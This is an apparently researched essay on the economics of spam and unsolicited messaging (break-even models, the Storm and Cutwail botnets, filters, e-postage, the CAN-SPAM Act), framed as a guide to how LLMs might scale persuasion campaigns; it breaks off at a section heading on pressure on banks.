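# What past collapses in communication costs predict about scaled AI persuasion campaigns

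## What it costs to reach and persuade a stranger

Unsolicited communication is any message or call that reaches someone who did not ask for it. Advertising, charity appeals, political canvassing and much fraud depend on it. For most of the twentieth century, senders had to pay for postage, telephone workers or canvassers, which kept the volume down. Most of that expense has disappeared since the 1990s. Email let a sender reach millions of addresses from one computer, internet telephony did much the same for voice calls, and text messages, chat apps and social media accounts followed. Ordinary businesses, criminals and covert political operators adopted each of these. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write and converse, now reduce a different expense, the labour of talking to people who respond.

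A short calculation explains much about who starts sending messages when contacting a stranger becomes nearly free, who suffers for it, and what restores order. It applies equally to a scam email, an automated phone call and a chatbot that argues for a candidate.

### The sender's calculation

A sender pays *m*, the delivery cost, to reach one stranger with a message or call. Most people ignore it, but a share *r*, the reply rate, answer or start a conversation. Each conversation costs the sender *h*, the conversation cost, in wages or computing. A share *q* of conversations, the conversion rate, end in what the sender wants, such as a sale, a payment or a changed vote. Each success is worth *v* to the sender, the gain.

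An average conversation therefore brings in *qv* and costs *h*, which leaves *qv − h*. Only a fraction *r* of contacts lead to a conversation, while every contact costs *m*. The expected profit per contact is

*r*(*qv − h*) − *m*

Setting this to zero and solving for *r* gives the break-even reply rate, *m*/(*qv − h*). Above that rate, every further message adds to the expected profit, so the sender has a reason to message every address on the list. The formula applies only if a reply is worth pursuing, which requires *qv* to exceed *h*, or equivalently *q* to exceed *h*/*v*. If *qv* is less than *h*, each reply loses money on average, and sending is unprofitable even when delivery is free.

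The acquisition cost is what a sender pays to get one person into a conversation. For messages it is *m*/*r*, since a sender who gets one reply per hundred letters has paid for all hundred. Senders can also buy conversations more directly, with adverts or by paying people to take part.

*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) starts from a standard premise in the economics of online crime, that a criminal who works for money must on average gain more than he spends, including on failed attempts. His spending includes the cost of finding victims and of turning access into cash. Herley then separates attacks whose total cost barely rises when the number of targets doubles, such as bulk email, from attacks whose cost grows in proportion to the number of targets because each one takes effort. The advance-fee scam, in which a stranger promises a fortune in return for an upfront payment,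 combines the two. It opens with a mass mailing and then, as Herley observes, turns into labour-intensive manipulation of whoever replied. Delivery cost is the cost of the first stage, and conversation cost is the cost of the second. A technology can cut one without changing the other.

The second condition also follows from an earlier paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012). Herley shows that attacking everybody in a group pays only if the share of worthwhile targets exceeds *C*/(*G + C*), where *C* is the cost of a failed attempt and *G* is the net gain from a success. If the group is the people who reply, *C* is *h* and *G* is *v − h*, so the threshold is again *h*/*v*.

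The formula leaves out fixed costs. A campaign has to pay for software, address lists and servers before it sends the first message, so if it makes only a small profit on each contact, it needs a large number of contacts to cover them. Herley similarly argues against treating the cost of online crime as zero. If it were zero, spam would crowd out all other traffic, and we would have to explain why there is so little of it.

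### An invented example

These figures are made up for easy arithmetic. A conversation costs $20 of somebody's time, 5% of conversations succeed, and a success brings in $1,000. The average conversation therefore brings in $50 and costs $20, a net gain of $30. At $0.50 a letter, the sender breaks even if about 1.7% of recipients reply (0.50/30). At $50 per million emails, the break-even rate is about 1.7 replies per million.

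| Delivery | Conversation cost (*h*) | Conversion rate (*q*) | Value of a reply (*qv − h*) | Break-even reply rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, $0.50 | $20 | 5% | $30 | 1.7% |
| Email, $50 per million | $20 | 5% | $30 | 1.7 per million |
| Email, $50 per million | $20 | 1% | −$10 | none |
| Email, $50 per million | $0.05 | 5% | $49.95 | 1.0 per million |
| Email, $50 per million | $0.05 | 1% | $9.95 | 5.0 per million |

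Suppose that ten people in a million reply. The scheme would be hopeless by post. By email, a mailing of 100 million messages costs $5,000 and produces 1,000 conversations, which cost another $20,000. Fifty of them succeed and bring in $50,000, for a profit of $25,000. Conversation now accounts for four-fifths of the spending. Cheap delivery left any sender who had to talk to people in roughly this position, and spam was the first large test of the arithmetic.

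AI can cut the cost of a conversation to $0.05. This lowers the conversion rate that makes a reply worth pursuing from 2% to 0.005%, or from one success in 50 conversations to one in 20,000. Little changes for good prospects. At a 5% conversion rate, the break-even reply rate falls only from 1.7 to 1.0 per million. The main change is that the sender can now profit from people who were previously not worth pursuing. A conversation with someone who has a 1% chance of paying goes from an expected loss of $10 to an expected gain of $9.95.

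The 400-fold fall leaves out the cost of getting people to reply. A sender deciding whether to send anything has to count that cost too, so the condition becomes *q* > (*h* + *m*/*r*)/*v*. If it costs $5 to draw a person into a conversation, the same cut in *h* lowers the required conversion rate from 2.5% to about 0.5%, only a fivefold fall. Cheaper conversation therefore helps senders most when they can already get attention cheaply.

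### The costs that fall on other people

In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) write that where anyone can write to anyone, a sender sends a message whenever it is worth more to the sender than it costs to send. The sender does not consider what the recipient gains or loses by reading it, including time. They count attempts to "persuade, offend, poll, or defraud" among the messages that senders want to send but recipients do not want to get.

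Economists call such a cost an externality, a cost that the sender imposes on others and does not pay. In the invented mailing, suppose that dealing with an unwanted email takes a tenth of a cent's worth of each recipient's time. Nobody would notice that, but over 100 million messages it adds up to $100,000, four times the sender's profit. If the business is a fraud, the victims have lost another $50,000. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, use the term "externality ratio" for what spam costs everyone else divided by what the senders take in. Leaving aside the victims' losses, the ratio here would be two.

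Senders also harm one another. *Information Congestion* (Anderson and de Palma, 2008) treats a person's attention as common property, like a fishery open to any boat. If *n* messages arrive and the recipient examines *φ* of them at random, each message has a *φ*/*n* chance of being examined. Senders keep joining until the least profitable one only just covers the delivery cost *m*, so that (*φ*/*n*)*π* = *m*, where *π* is what that sender expects to earn from an examined message. When *m* falls, senders with less to gain join, and the chance of attention drops for everyone, including sellers whose offers the recipient would have liked. People decide how many messages to examine by the average quality they expect, so a worse mix can lead them to examine fewer. The reply rate in the formula therefore depends on how many others are sending, and it tends to fall as delivery gets cheaper.

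The textbook remedy is to make sending messages expensive again. Van Zandt (2004) explains in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication* that a higher price moves the work of screening from receivers to senders, who already know what their messages contain. Anderson and de Palma mention Bill Gates's suggestion of email postage at a penny or less. A penny per email would raise the break-even reply rate in the invented example from 1.7 per million to about 330 per million, enough to make that business unprofitable.

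Postage would do much less against a swindler after somebody's life savings. With a gain of $100,000 and the other figures unchanged, the swindler would break even with postage at about two victims per million messages. A price on sending favors messages that are worth a lot to the sender. Anderson and de Palma argue, loosely by their own account, that these will often be the ones worth most to the recipient as well, because both sides gain when the recipient is interested in the product. That seems reasonable for advertising, but the argument fails for fraud, where the sender's gain is the victim's loss. Loder and colleagues likewise find that a flat tax lets some harmful messages through and stops some useful ones. They prefer that the sender post a bond, in an amount set by the recipient, which the recipient can choose to claim.

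### Filtering, authentication and liability

Three other kinds of countermeasure matter more for what follows. One is filtering, which lowers the reply rate by removing unwanted messages, based on their content, source or pattern, before a person sees them. A filter that stops 80% of the invented mailing cuts replies from ten per million messages to two, and the sender still makes a little money. A filter that stops 99% cuts replies to a tenth of a reply per million, worth $3 against a delivery cost of $50, so sending more messages increases the loss. The last few percentage points of a filter's accuracy can therefore decide whether a campaign is worth running. Filters also miss some unwanted messages and block some legitimate ones, and senders can rewrite their messages to get around them.

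Sender authentication is technical proof that a message or call comes from the domain, number or account it names. It does not establish that the sender is honest, since a criminal can register a domain and authenticate it. Loder and colleagues explain that authentication is still useful because it addresses forgery, which would otherwise defeat a list of approved senders. It does not fix lists of banned senders, which fail if a banned sender can get a new name for free. Charging for new identities helps with this. If an account costs $1 and sends 1,000 messages before the provider closes it, it adds a tenth of a cent to the delivery cost of each message, which is 20 times what the email itself cost in the example.

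A liability rule decides who pays when a message causes a loss. Making the sender liable achieves little when the sender hides behind hijacked computers and foreign jurisdictions and nobody can find them. Lawmakers can instead put the loss on a company that handled the message or the money. A bank that must refund defrauded customers has a reason to hold up suspicious transfers, and every scam transfer it stops lowers the scammer's conversion rate. The rule turns part of the externality into a business expense for a company that can reduce it. It can also make that company so cautious that it holds up or blocks legitimate payments and calls.

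### When the gain is a changed opinion

Fraud and persuasion fit the same formula, but *v* means something different in each. A fraudster's gain is money, which has to pass through a bank, card network or other channel that can refuse it. A persuader's gain is a changed opinion or vote. That doesn't require a payment between the two people, so there may be no transaction to block or refund.

The gain from changing votes also isn't proportional to the number changed. Fifty successful frauds are worth about 50 times as much as one, but a few thousand changed votes can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how close the election is. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models this with a ruling group that wants a policy that needs majority support. The cost of moving opinion rises ever more steeply with the share of the public the group has to move. When the group has no later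 decisions to plan for, it either raises support just to the halfway mark or leaves opinion alone. Cheaper persuasion makes larger shifts in opinion worth paying for, so it becomes worth spending some money on contests that once looked lost.

A persuader also has more trouble finding out what works than a fraudster, who can count payments. A campaign cannot tell which of its supporters would have supported it anyway, so it has to compare people who received the message with a similar group who did not. The persuasion effect is the difference in support between the two groups, in percentage points. An effect of five points corresponds to a conversion rate of 5%.

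Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and they object that research on LLMs has concentrated almost entirely on acceptance. Campaigns have to spend heavily on adverts, phone banks and canvassers to reach people, whereas experimenters put the message directly in front of their subjects. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as the average.

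The natural measure for a persuader is therefore the cost of changing one mind, (*m*/*r* + *h*)/*q*. With invented figures of $5 to start a conversation, $20 to conduct it and a 5% conversion rate, changing one mind costs $500. Cutting the cost of conducting the conversation to $0.05 lowers the total to $101, of which $100 is spent on getting attention.

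## Email and the business of spam, 1994–2012

In April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, two immigration lawyers in Arizona, posted an advertisement for their help with the US green card lottery to thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, a network of public message boards. Readers were furious, but other advertisers noticed how little it had cost, and bulk email soon followed. Many mail servers of the 1990s were open relays, which forwarded messages from anyone to anyone. A sender could give such a server one message and a long list of recipients, and the server's owner paid for delivery.

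Administrators closed the mail relays that spammers used and began to share blacklists of the internet addresses that spam came from. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) explain in *Spamalytics* that blacklists pushed spammers to send through other people's computers, which were not yet listed. This drove the growth of large botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In response to filters that examined the text of messages, spammers varied the wording of each one and sent even more. By the late 2000s botnets were sending about 85% of more than 100 billion spam messages a day, according to estimates cited by John, Moshchuk and colleagues (2009) in *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*. Six botnets sent 79% of the spam that reached the University of Washington.

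### Merchants, advertisers and senders

By then most spammers were advertising other people's shops. The best view of this arrangement comes from *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012), which analyzed the leaked records of three online pharmacy businesses, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, covering more than $185 million in sales. The leaks resulted from a feud between the owners. The researchers had earlier placed test orders with all three businesses, and they found every order correctly recorded.

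Each business was an "affiliate program". It supplied the web shop, took card payments, dealt with complaints, and arranged for suppliers to post the drugs, typically from India. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, found the customers through spam or by manipulating search results, and usually earned 30–40% of each sale. The program paid only for sales, so it did not have to guess which advertising tricks would work. An affiliate whose program shut down could take its botnet to another program.

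Affiliates without a botnet could rent one. *The Underground Economy of Spam* (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011) describes the Cutwail botnet, drawing on 16 of its servers that hosting companies gave the researchers access to in August 2010. Cutwail's customers got a web interface in Russian or English, an instruction manual and a support team. They could run a draft through a copy of a common spam filter and reword it until it passed.

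The researchers also obtained a copy of a private forum for spammers, where sellers advertised their prices. A million email addresses cost $25 to $50, and 10,000 infected computers cost about $300 to $800. Sending small quantities cost $100 to $500 per million emails. eWeek reported that the security firm Kaspersky found a similar price, $150 to $200. Larger customers could pay $10,000 a month for the capacity to send 100 million emails a day, which is about $3.30 per million if they used all of it.

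Rao and Reiley use a price of $20 to $50 per million emails. A manuscript of their article describes the monthly rental as 10 million emails a day, which would make the price $33 per million. The larger capacity, which works out to $3.30 per million, fits Cutwail's records better. Mail servers had accepted 517 billion of its messages since June 2009, out of 1.7 trillion attempts. At $3.30 per million, the accepted messages would have brought in $1.7 million, the low end of the $1.7 million to $4.2 million that Stone-Gross and colleagues estimate the operators made in profit.

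### What 350 million emails sold

Although anyone with an inbox could count spam, only the spammers knew how many people bought anything from it. Joshua Corman of IBM said that spam from one botnet, Storm, was generating "millions and millions of dollars every day". Kanich and colleagues later measured Storm's sales by infiltrating the botnet.

Storm had three layers. Master servers, which its operators probably ran themselves, issued the work, and worker machines requested tasks and sent the emails. Proxies, which were also infected computers, relayed instructions to the workers and delivery reports back to the servers. An infected machine became a proxy if other computers could reach it from outside, so the researchers infected eight machines of their own and waited for workers to connect. Each task contained a message template, a list of addresses and web links. The researchers changed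 the links to point to their own sites, added a few test email accounts to the address lists, and passed the tasks on to the workers, which sent the spam as usual.

The researchers' pharmacy site was a near-exact copy of the one that Storm normally advertised. Visitors could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page, so the site never collected names or card numbers. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale, though they could not confirm that the visitor would have completed the purchase. They discarded visits by automated programs, many of which belonged to security researchers. They argued that the experiment could only reduce harm, because the same people would have received the same spam anyway and those who clicked now landed on a harmless site.

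The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The pill campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million emails. The researchers could not tell how many of the emails that mail servers accepted reached an inbox rather than a spam folder. Two other campaigns offered a free electronic postcard, and the software that supposedly displayed it would normally have infected the recipient's computer. The researchers replaced that software with a harmless program, which ran on 541 machines. That is about one for every 230,000 emails, roughly 50 times the rate of pill sales.

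The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $100 a day, and all but one were for male-enhancement products. The researchers estimated that their proxies had handled 1.5% of Storm's workers, which implies about $7,000 a day for the whole botnet, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was active. At the higher rate, a year without interruption would bring in $3.5 million.

Twenty-eight sales are too few for a precise yearly figure. Chance variation alone gives a 95% range of about $2.3 million to $5.1 million, and this leaves out uncertainty about the 1.5% share and about whether those weeks were typical. Kanich and colleagues call the assumption that the weeks were typical "admittedly dangerous" and warn other researchers against applying their conversion rates elsewhere.

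The leaked pharmacy records suggest the true figure may have been lower. McCoy and colleagues found that SpamIt paid Storm's operator only $169,000 in total for directly advertising its sites. At a commission of 30–40%, that implies sales of about $420,000 to $560,000. The operator may have earned more from other programs or by renting Storm out, so the payments do not refute the estimate. Both figures are a tiny fraction of millions of dollars a day.

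### Whether the campaign could pay

These numbers can be used in the break-even condition if a visit to the site counts as a reply. The reply rate *r* was 30 per million emails, and the conversion rate *q* was 0.27%, since 28 of 10,522 visits led to an attempted purchase. An average order was worth about $98. Kanich and colleagues assume that the sender would keep half, so the gain *v* was about $49. The conversation cost *h* was close to zero because the selling happened on a web page. A visitor was therefore worth about 13 cents to the sender, and a million emails about $3.90.

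| Delivery cost per million emails | Visits needed per million | Delivery cost per sale |
|---|---|---|
| $80 (retail price in *Spamalytics*) | 616 | $993 |
| $50 (Rao and Reiley, high) | 385 | $621 |
| $20 (Rao and Reiley, low) | 154 | $248 |
| $3.30 (Cutwail, monthly rental) | 25 | $41 |

With 30 visits per million and earnings of $49 per sale, the sender would have made a profit only with the monthly rental, and only a small one. At a 40% commission, the sender would have earned $39 per sale and lost money even with the rental. These figures assume that the sender paid for every attempt. If the sender had paid only for messages that a mail server accepted, the cost per sale would have been about three-quarters lower, but sending at $20 per million would still have lost money.

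Storm kept advertising the pharmacy, so somebody was presumably making a profit. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves and never paid the retail price. The pharmacy emails went to nearly the same mix of addresses as the postcard emails, which only the botnet's owners had a reason to send. In that case the main expense was writing and maintaining the software, which the researchers guess cost as much as two or three good programmers. They found this encouraging, since a business with such thin margins might not survive if defenses got much better.

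Email was much cheaper to deliver than post, but senders lost most of that saving because so few people responded. *Spamalytics* gives rough estimates of $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters for advertising by mail, with an average response of about 2%. At the lower price, a response costs about $12. Email at $80 per million was about 3,000 times cheaper to deliver than the cheapest letter, but one sale took $993 worth of it. The comparison is loose because the products and the measures of response differ.

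### Who earned the money

The leaked accounts also show that of every $100 RX-Promotion took in over seven months of 2010, about $38 went to affiliates, $18 to drugs and shipping, and $13 to payment processing. Fines, staff, web hosting and other expenses took about $15, which left the owners $16. McCoy and colleagues think that a net profit of 10–20% of revenue was typical of successful programs.

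The top 10% of affiliates brought in 75–90% of each program's revenue. The median affiliate earned $292 a year at GlavMed and $3,320 at SpamIt, which admitted spammers by invitation. The five most successful affiliates each made more than $1 million in a twelve-month period. Owning a large botnet did not guarantee a place among them. The operators of Rustock, one of the biggest botnets, received $1.9 million over the period covered by the records. The highest earner made $4.6 million from advertising on the web, without relying on email.

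Cheap delivery made some people rich, but most who tried spamming earned little. Competition for good affiliates pushed up the commissions that affiliate programs had to pay.

### What spam cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, a ratio of about 100 to 1.

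Joshua Gans, an economist who discussed Rao and Reiley's paper at a conference, explains their cost estimate in Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012). About $14 billion of it is users' time. Rao and Reiley assume that each spam email that gets past the filters takes five seconds to deal with, and they value that time at $25 an hour. Each email therefore costs about 3.5 cents, so $14 billion implies roughly 400 billion such emails a year. The remaining $6.5 billion is the cost of technology, including protective software and extra servers. Mail systems needed the extra servers because spam raised the capacity they required more than fivefold, according to a passage from the article in the New Statesman.

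The revenue figure relies on researchers who had infiltrated or monitored the business, as Kanich and colleagues did with Storm, but an independent method produces a similar estimate. In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) placed orders with online shops that numbered their orders consecutively, so the difference between two order numbers showed roughly how many orders had come in between. They estimated more than 82,000 orders a month at seven leading pharmacies and 37,000 at three sellers of counterfeit software, including some orders that the card companies would have declined. At $120 an order, roughly the average in GlavMed's and SpamIt's records, the pharmacies would have taken in close to $120 million a year. Some of those sales came from search results rather than email, so $200 million for spam looks plausible and perhaps generous.

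The cost estimate is much weaker, and it depends most on the assumption that each message takes five seconds of a user's time. Gans asked around and concluded that one second was more realistic, which cuts the cost of users' time from $14 billion to $2.8 billion, the total cost to $9.3 billion, and the ratio to about 47:1. He also doubts the technology figure, because some of what businesses pay for protection is income for security companies. Without any technology cost, the ratio would be 70:1 at five seconds per message and 14:1 at one second.

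It is also unclear what area the $20 billion covers, because the article's abstract describes it as American costs and the passage in the New Statesman calls it the worldwide total. If the abstract is right, the ratio compares American losses with worldwide revenue, and the global ratio would be higher. Using profit instead of revenue would also raise the ratio. RX-Promotion's owners and affiliates together kept only about 54% of sales, before the affiliates paid their own costs.

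In their working paper, Rao and Reiley put spam's ratio of social cost to private gain at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from driving. The implied ratio for car theft is about 33:1, which is high because a thief usually gets far less for a car than the owner loses. Spam is still more wasteful than car theft if a message takes one second, but not if the technology cost is also close to zero. Pollution's ratio, at 1:1 or less, is far below spam's on any of these assumptions.

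The ratio ignores the benefit to recipients who wanted the emails. Chiao and MacKie-Mason (2012) argue that non-deceptive commercial spam is advertising, for which there is real demand, and more than a million people did buy from GlavMed or SpamIt. But even if buyers valued their purchases at twice what they paid, counting that benefit would only halve the ratio. Gans objects more broadly that the expense is the price of an email system in which strangers can write to one another. On that view, the $20 billion a year should be compared with the value of open email, which is presumably far greater.

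None of these adjustments makes spam a large source of income. At 100 billion messages a day, $200 million a year comes to about $5.50 per million messages, close to the $7.90 per million that Storm generated in sales. Because delivery was nearly free, spammers sent an enormous number of messages, and the burden on recipients and mail providers grew with the volume. The spammers' income, however, was limited by how few people would buy.

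Selling through web pages probably limited spammers as well. A page could take thousands of orders at almost no cost, but it worked best for orders of around $100 that people would place without asking questions. Criminals who wanted a victim's savings generally still had to pay for conversations with the victim, as advance-fee scammers did.

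## What reduced spam: filters, authentication and pressure on payments, 2002–2026

Storm's pharmacy campaign earned the sender about $4 per million emails, so even an imperfect countermeasure could make spam unprofitable. It could hide the messages from recipients, add a few dollars to the cost of sending each million, or block the sale. From 2002 onward, engineers, economists and lawmakers tried all three.

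### Filters that count words

The first filters followed hand-written rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules flagged more real mail. Graham then tried using statistics to pick the words, an approach called Bayesian filtering after the rule of probability it uses.

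The filter starts with two piles of old mail, in Graham's case about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It calculates a word's rate in each pile by dividing the word's occurrences by the number of messages. The word's score is its spam rate divided by the sum of its spam rate and twice its legitimate rate. Graham doubled the legitimate rate because losing a real email is far worse than seeing an unwanted one. Suppose a word occurs 200 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail. The rates are 0.05 and 0.00125, so the score is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0025), or about 0.95. Graham limited scores to between 0.01 and 0.99 and gave unfamiliar words 0.4.

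When a new message arrives, the filter takes the fifteen words whose scores are farthest from 0.5 and combines their scores, which amounts to multiplying their odds. In Graham's mail "sex" scored 0.97, or odds of about 32 to 1 that the message was spam, and "sexy" scored 0.99, or 99 to 1. Together they give odds of about 3,200 to 1, a probability of 99.97%, well above Graham's cutoff of 90%. Innocent words lower the odds in the same way. If the same message also contained two words that scored 0.01, the odds would fall to about 1 to 3 and the message would get through. The multiplication treats words as independent evidence even when they are related, as "sex" and "sexy" are, so the probabilities are often too extreme.

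Graham's filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate ones. It was trained and tested on one person's mail, but Graham saw the personal training as a strength. Messages about the programming language Lisp were almost always real mail for him and would mean nothing to most people, so a spammer could not write one message that would get past everyone's filter. Graham expected spammers to resort to bland notes with a link, which few people would click, and then to give up.

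Most spammers kept going despite the filters. Loder and colleagues cite an estimate that one-letter substitutions, misspellings and odd spacing give more than 6 × 10²⁰ ways to write "Viagra", and reports from internet providers that spammers responded to filter changes in as little as two hours. Odd spellings did not work for long against filters that kept learning, because legitimate mail rarely contains them. But at a few dollars per million messages, a spammer could lose most of his readers and make up the loss by sending more. Filters greatly reduced the spam people saw, even as the total amount grew.

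### Why large providers had an advantage

A large email provider can learn about a new spam campaign from all its users' mail, while a personal filter learns only from its owner's. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes how Gmail counted every click on "Report Spam" or "Not Spam" for or against the domain and internet address that the message came from. Gmail combined these reports with its automatic verdicts to give each source a reputation. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007) summarizes an earlier Google paper on how the scores worked. If less than about 5% of a sender's mail was good, Gmail treated all of it as spam. If more than about 80% was good, Gmail let the mail through. A statistical filter examined mail from senders in between. Most senders were near one end or the other, so the wording of their messages had little effect on how Gmail classified them.

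Large email providers have an advantage in using recipients' reports to block spam. Suppose that one recipient in 1,000 reports a new campaign and a provider blocks the sender after 20 reports. About 20,000 copies get through first, which is 0.2% of the total for a provider that receives ten million. A company with 500 mailboxes will probably never collect 20 reports, so its employees get every copy.

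Small operators tried to pool their information through two shared systems, Vipul's Razor and the Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses, which let independent mail servers compare fingerprints of the messages they received. *Banker's Hours* (Tow, 2026), an essay by an engineer who runs his own mail server, says that spammers fed both systems bad data, because anyone could contribute anonymously. Tow also complains that small, honest senders cannot build enough of a reputation to be sure that Gmail and Outlook will deliver their mail, so efforts to stop spam also made email less reliable for people who had never sent any.

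Providers that filter by reputation may not learn of their mistakes, because many users never report spam and a large number hardly ever look in the spam folder, as Taylor and colleagues write. Spammers also began to exploit the good reputations of well-known email services by opening thousands of accounts there. The services made new users solve a visual puzzle, called a CAPTCHA, to prove they were human. Lecture notes on the economics of spam from MIT's computer security course list prices of about a tenth of a cent to have a person solve a CAPTCHA and one to five cents for a hijacked webmail account. If each hijacked account sends 1,000 messages before the provider closes it, the accounts alone cost $10 to $50 per million messages, which is 3 to 15 times what Cutwail's largest customers paid for delivery.

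### Charging the sender

Economists suggested raising the cost of spam more directly by charging senders. Money was awkward to collect, so Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 that senders spend computing time instead. The best-known version is hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an arbitrary number, and runs the result through a function that produces an unpredictable string of digits. It keeps changing the number until the string begins with enough zeros. This can take a great many attempts, but the recipient's computer can check the answer in one. Because the puzzle includes the address and the time, the sender cannot reuse an old answer for somebody else.

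A proof-of-work puzzle has to be hard enough to stop spammers but easy enough for everyone else. *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) calculated whether any level of difficulty would do both. Laurie and Clayton estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists.

Laurie and Clayton first considered a spammer who buys his own computers. Each costs about $1 a day to run, and he wants another $1 a day for his work. Spammers were charging advertisers around 0.005 cents per email but had once charged 0.1 cents, and Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to that level. At a response rate of 0.003%, an advertiser could afford 0.1 cents if each sale earned $33, and some sellers were charging $59.95 for fake medicines that cost $2.50 to make. At that price, the spammer makes his $2 by sending 2,000 emails a day from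 each computer. To limit each computer to 2,000 emails, the puzzle for each email has to take 43 seconds. That limit is 33 times what an ordinary user sends, but only about 8 times after allowing for spammers' faster machines.

A spammer with hijacked computers pays for neither the machines nor the electricity. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked computers. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail, each of these could be allowed to send only 250 messages a day, so the puzzle a computer must solve before sending each email would have to take 346 seconds. An ordinary computer would then need almost six hours to send its 60 daily emails.

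Some people also send far more mail than average. In one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 1.56% sent more than four times the average and 0.62% more than eight times. Many people switch on their computers only to send mail, while a spammer's machines can run around the clock. When Laurie and Clayton applied the limits hour by hour, they found that puzzles would hinder 5% to 13% of legitimate users.

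Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable, according to the internet-industry site CircleID. By then, Adam Back had settled on a more modest use, in which an optional solved puzzle helped a message avoid the spam folder.

John Levine, a longtime writer on email policy, estimated in *How much money is there in e-postage?* (2005) that a bank handling real postage would have little money for checking stamps. Of 100 billion emails a day, 80 billion would be spam with no valid stamp and 10 billion would come from people the recipient already knew. The remaining 10 billion would carry penny stamps, raising $100 million a day. Levine assumed that internet providers would keep most of it and the bank would get 10%. The bank would therefore have $10 million a day to check 90 billion messages, about a hundredth of a cent for each, and every error would cost somebody money.

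The attention bond, the refundable deposit that Loder and colleagues preferred to a tax, was a more refined proposal. Only strangers would have to post one. In the invented mailing from the first section, a bond of a tenth of a cent would have turned the $25,000 profit into a $75,000 loss if every recipient had claimed it. Unlike a filter, a bond could also pay people to read messages they would otherwise have thrown away.

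In *Attention Bonds* (2008), Levine objected that criminals could cheat, either by inventing banks to vouch for worthless bonds or by tricking people into writing to them and keeping the money. Even if only one email in a hundred involved a bond, there would be roughly a thousand times as many transactions as PayPal handled, and a two-dollar bond would shut out many people in poor countries. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, raised the familiar problem of hijacked computers, since a criminal who controls one may also be able to spend its owner's money.

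Levine's best argument, which he credits to a friend, is that any payment system has to know who is sending, and a provider that knows this can judge senders by their record instead of charging them. Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, took the same view when five large American internet providers planned to charge businesses for guaranteed delivery. He argued in *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (2007) that a reputation system could reliably deliver honest bulk mail without charging nonprofits and startups.

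The economists were right that price matters. In an experiment that Loder and colleagues cite, people who had to pay for email sent fewer messages and chose recipients more carefully. Levine still thinks that a cheap channel needs some friction, though he calls e-postage a "Well Known Bad Idea" in *Why is there (still) spam...?* (2025). Filters provided that friction. If a filter stops 99.9% of spam, as Google says Gmail's defenses do, the sender pays for 1,000 messages to get one into an inbox. That costs a third of a cent at Cutwail's lowest price and five cents at $50 per million. Filtering therefore works much like postage that most honest senders do not have to pay.

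### What the CAN-SPAM Act changed

The US Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003. It allows companies to send commercial email to strangers if they identify themselves truthfully, give a physical address and stop when the recipient asks. It does not cover political appeals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and internet providers can sue violators, and the Justice Department can prosecute some offenses, but recipients cannot sue.

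The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) judged the law effective because legitimate marketers were following it and authorities and providers had brought more than 50 cases. The report credited better technology with reducing the amount of spam that reached inboxes. It also found that spam volume was leveling off, but the growth of botnets soon reversed that.

*An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2010) found that the law had no observable effect on how much spam people sent or received. Spammers' compliance improved on none of the three requirements examined and got worse on one.

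*Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) compares monthly enforcement with spam levels, using 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013. It reports that months with more trials and convictions tended to precede months with less spam. Fines made no difference, perhaps because successful spammers could afford them. More days in detention were associated with less spam, but more news reports of detentions were associated with more. Kigerl suggests that very short detentions may have emboldened other spammers. That is possible, but it looks like an explanation found after the fact. The link with convictions is more believable, although it may not show deterrence, because jailing the operator of a large botnet can reduce spam just by stopping him from sending it.

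Few spammers faced that risk. The FTC said it was difficult to find spammers, prove they were legally responsible and collect any money. Graham had predicted in 2002 that a law would help more indirectly, because businesses that obey it include standard text about unsubscribing, which filters easily recognize. On this view, a law could reduce the spam people see even if it had no effect on the criminals.

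### Pressure on the banks

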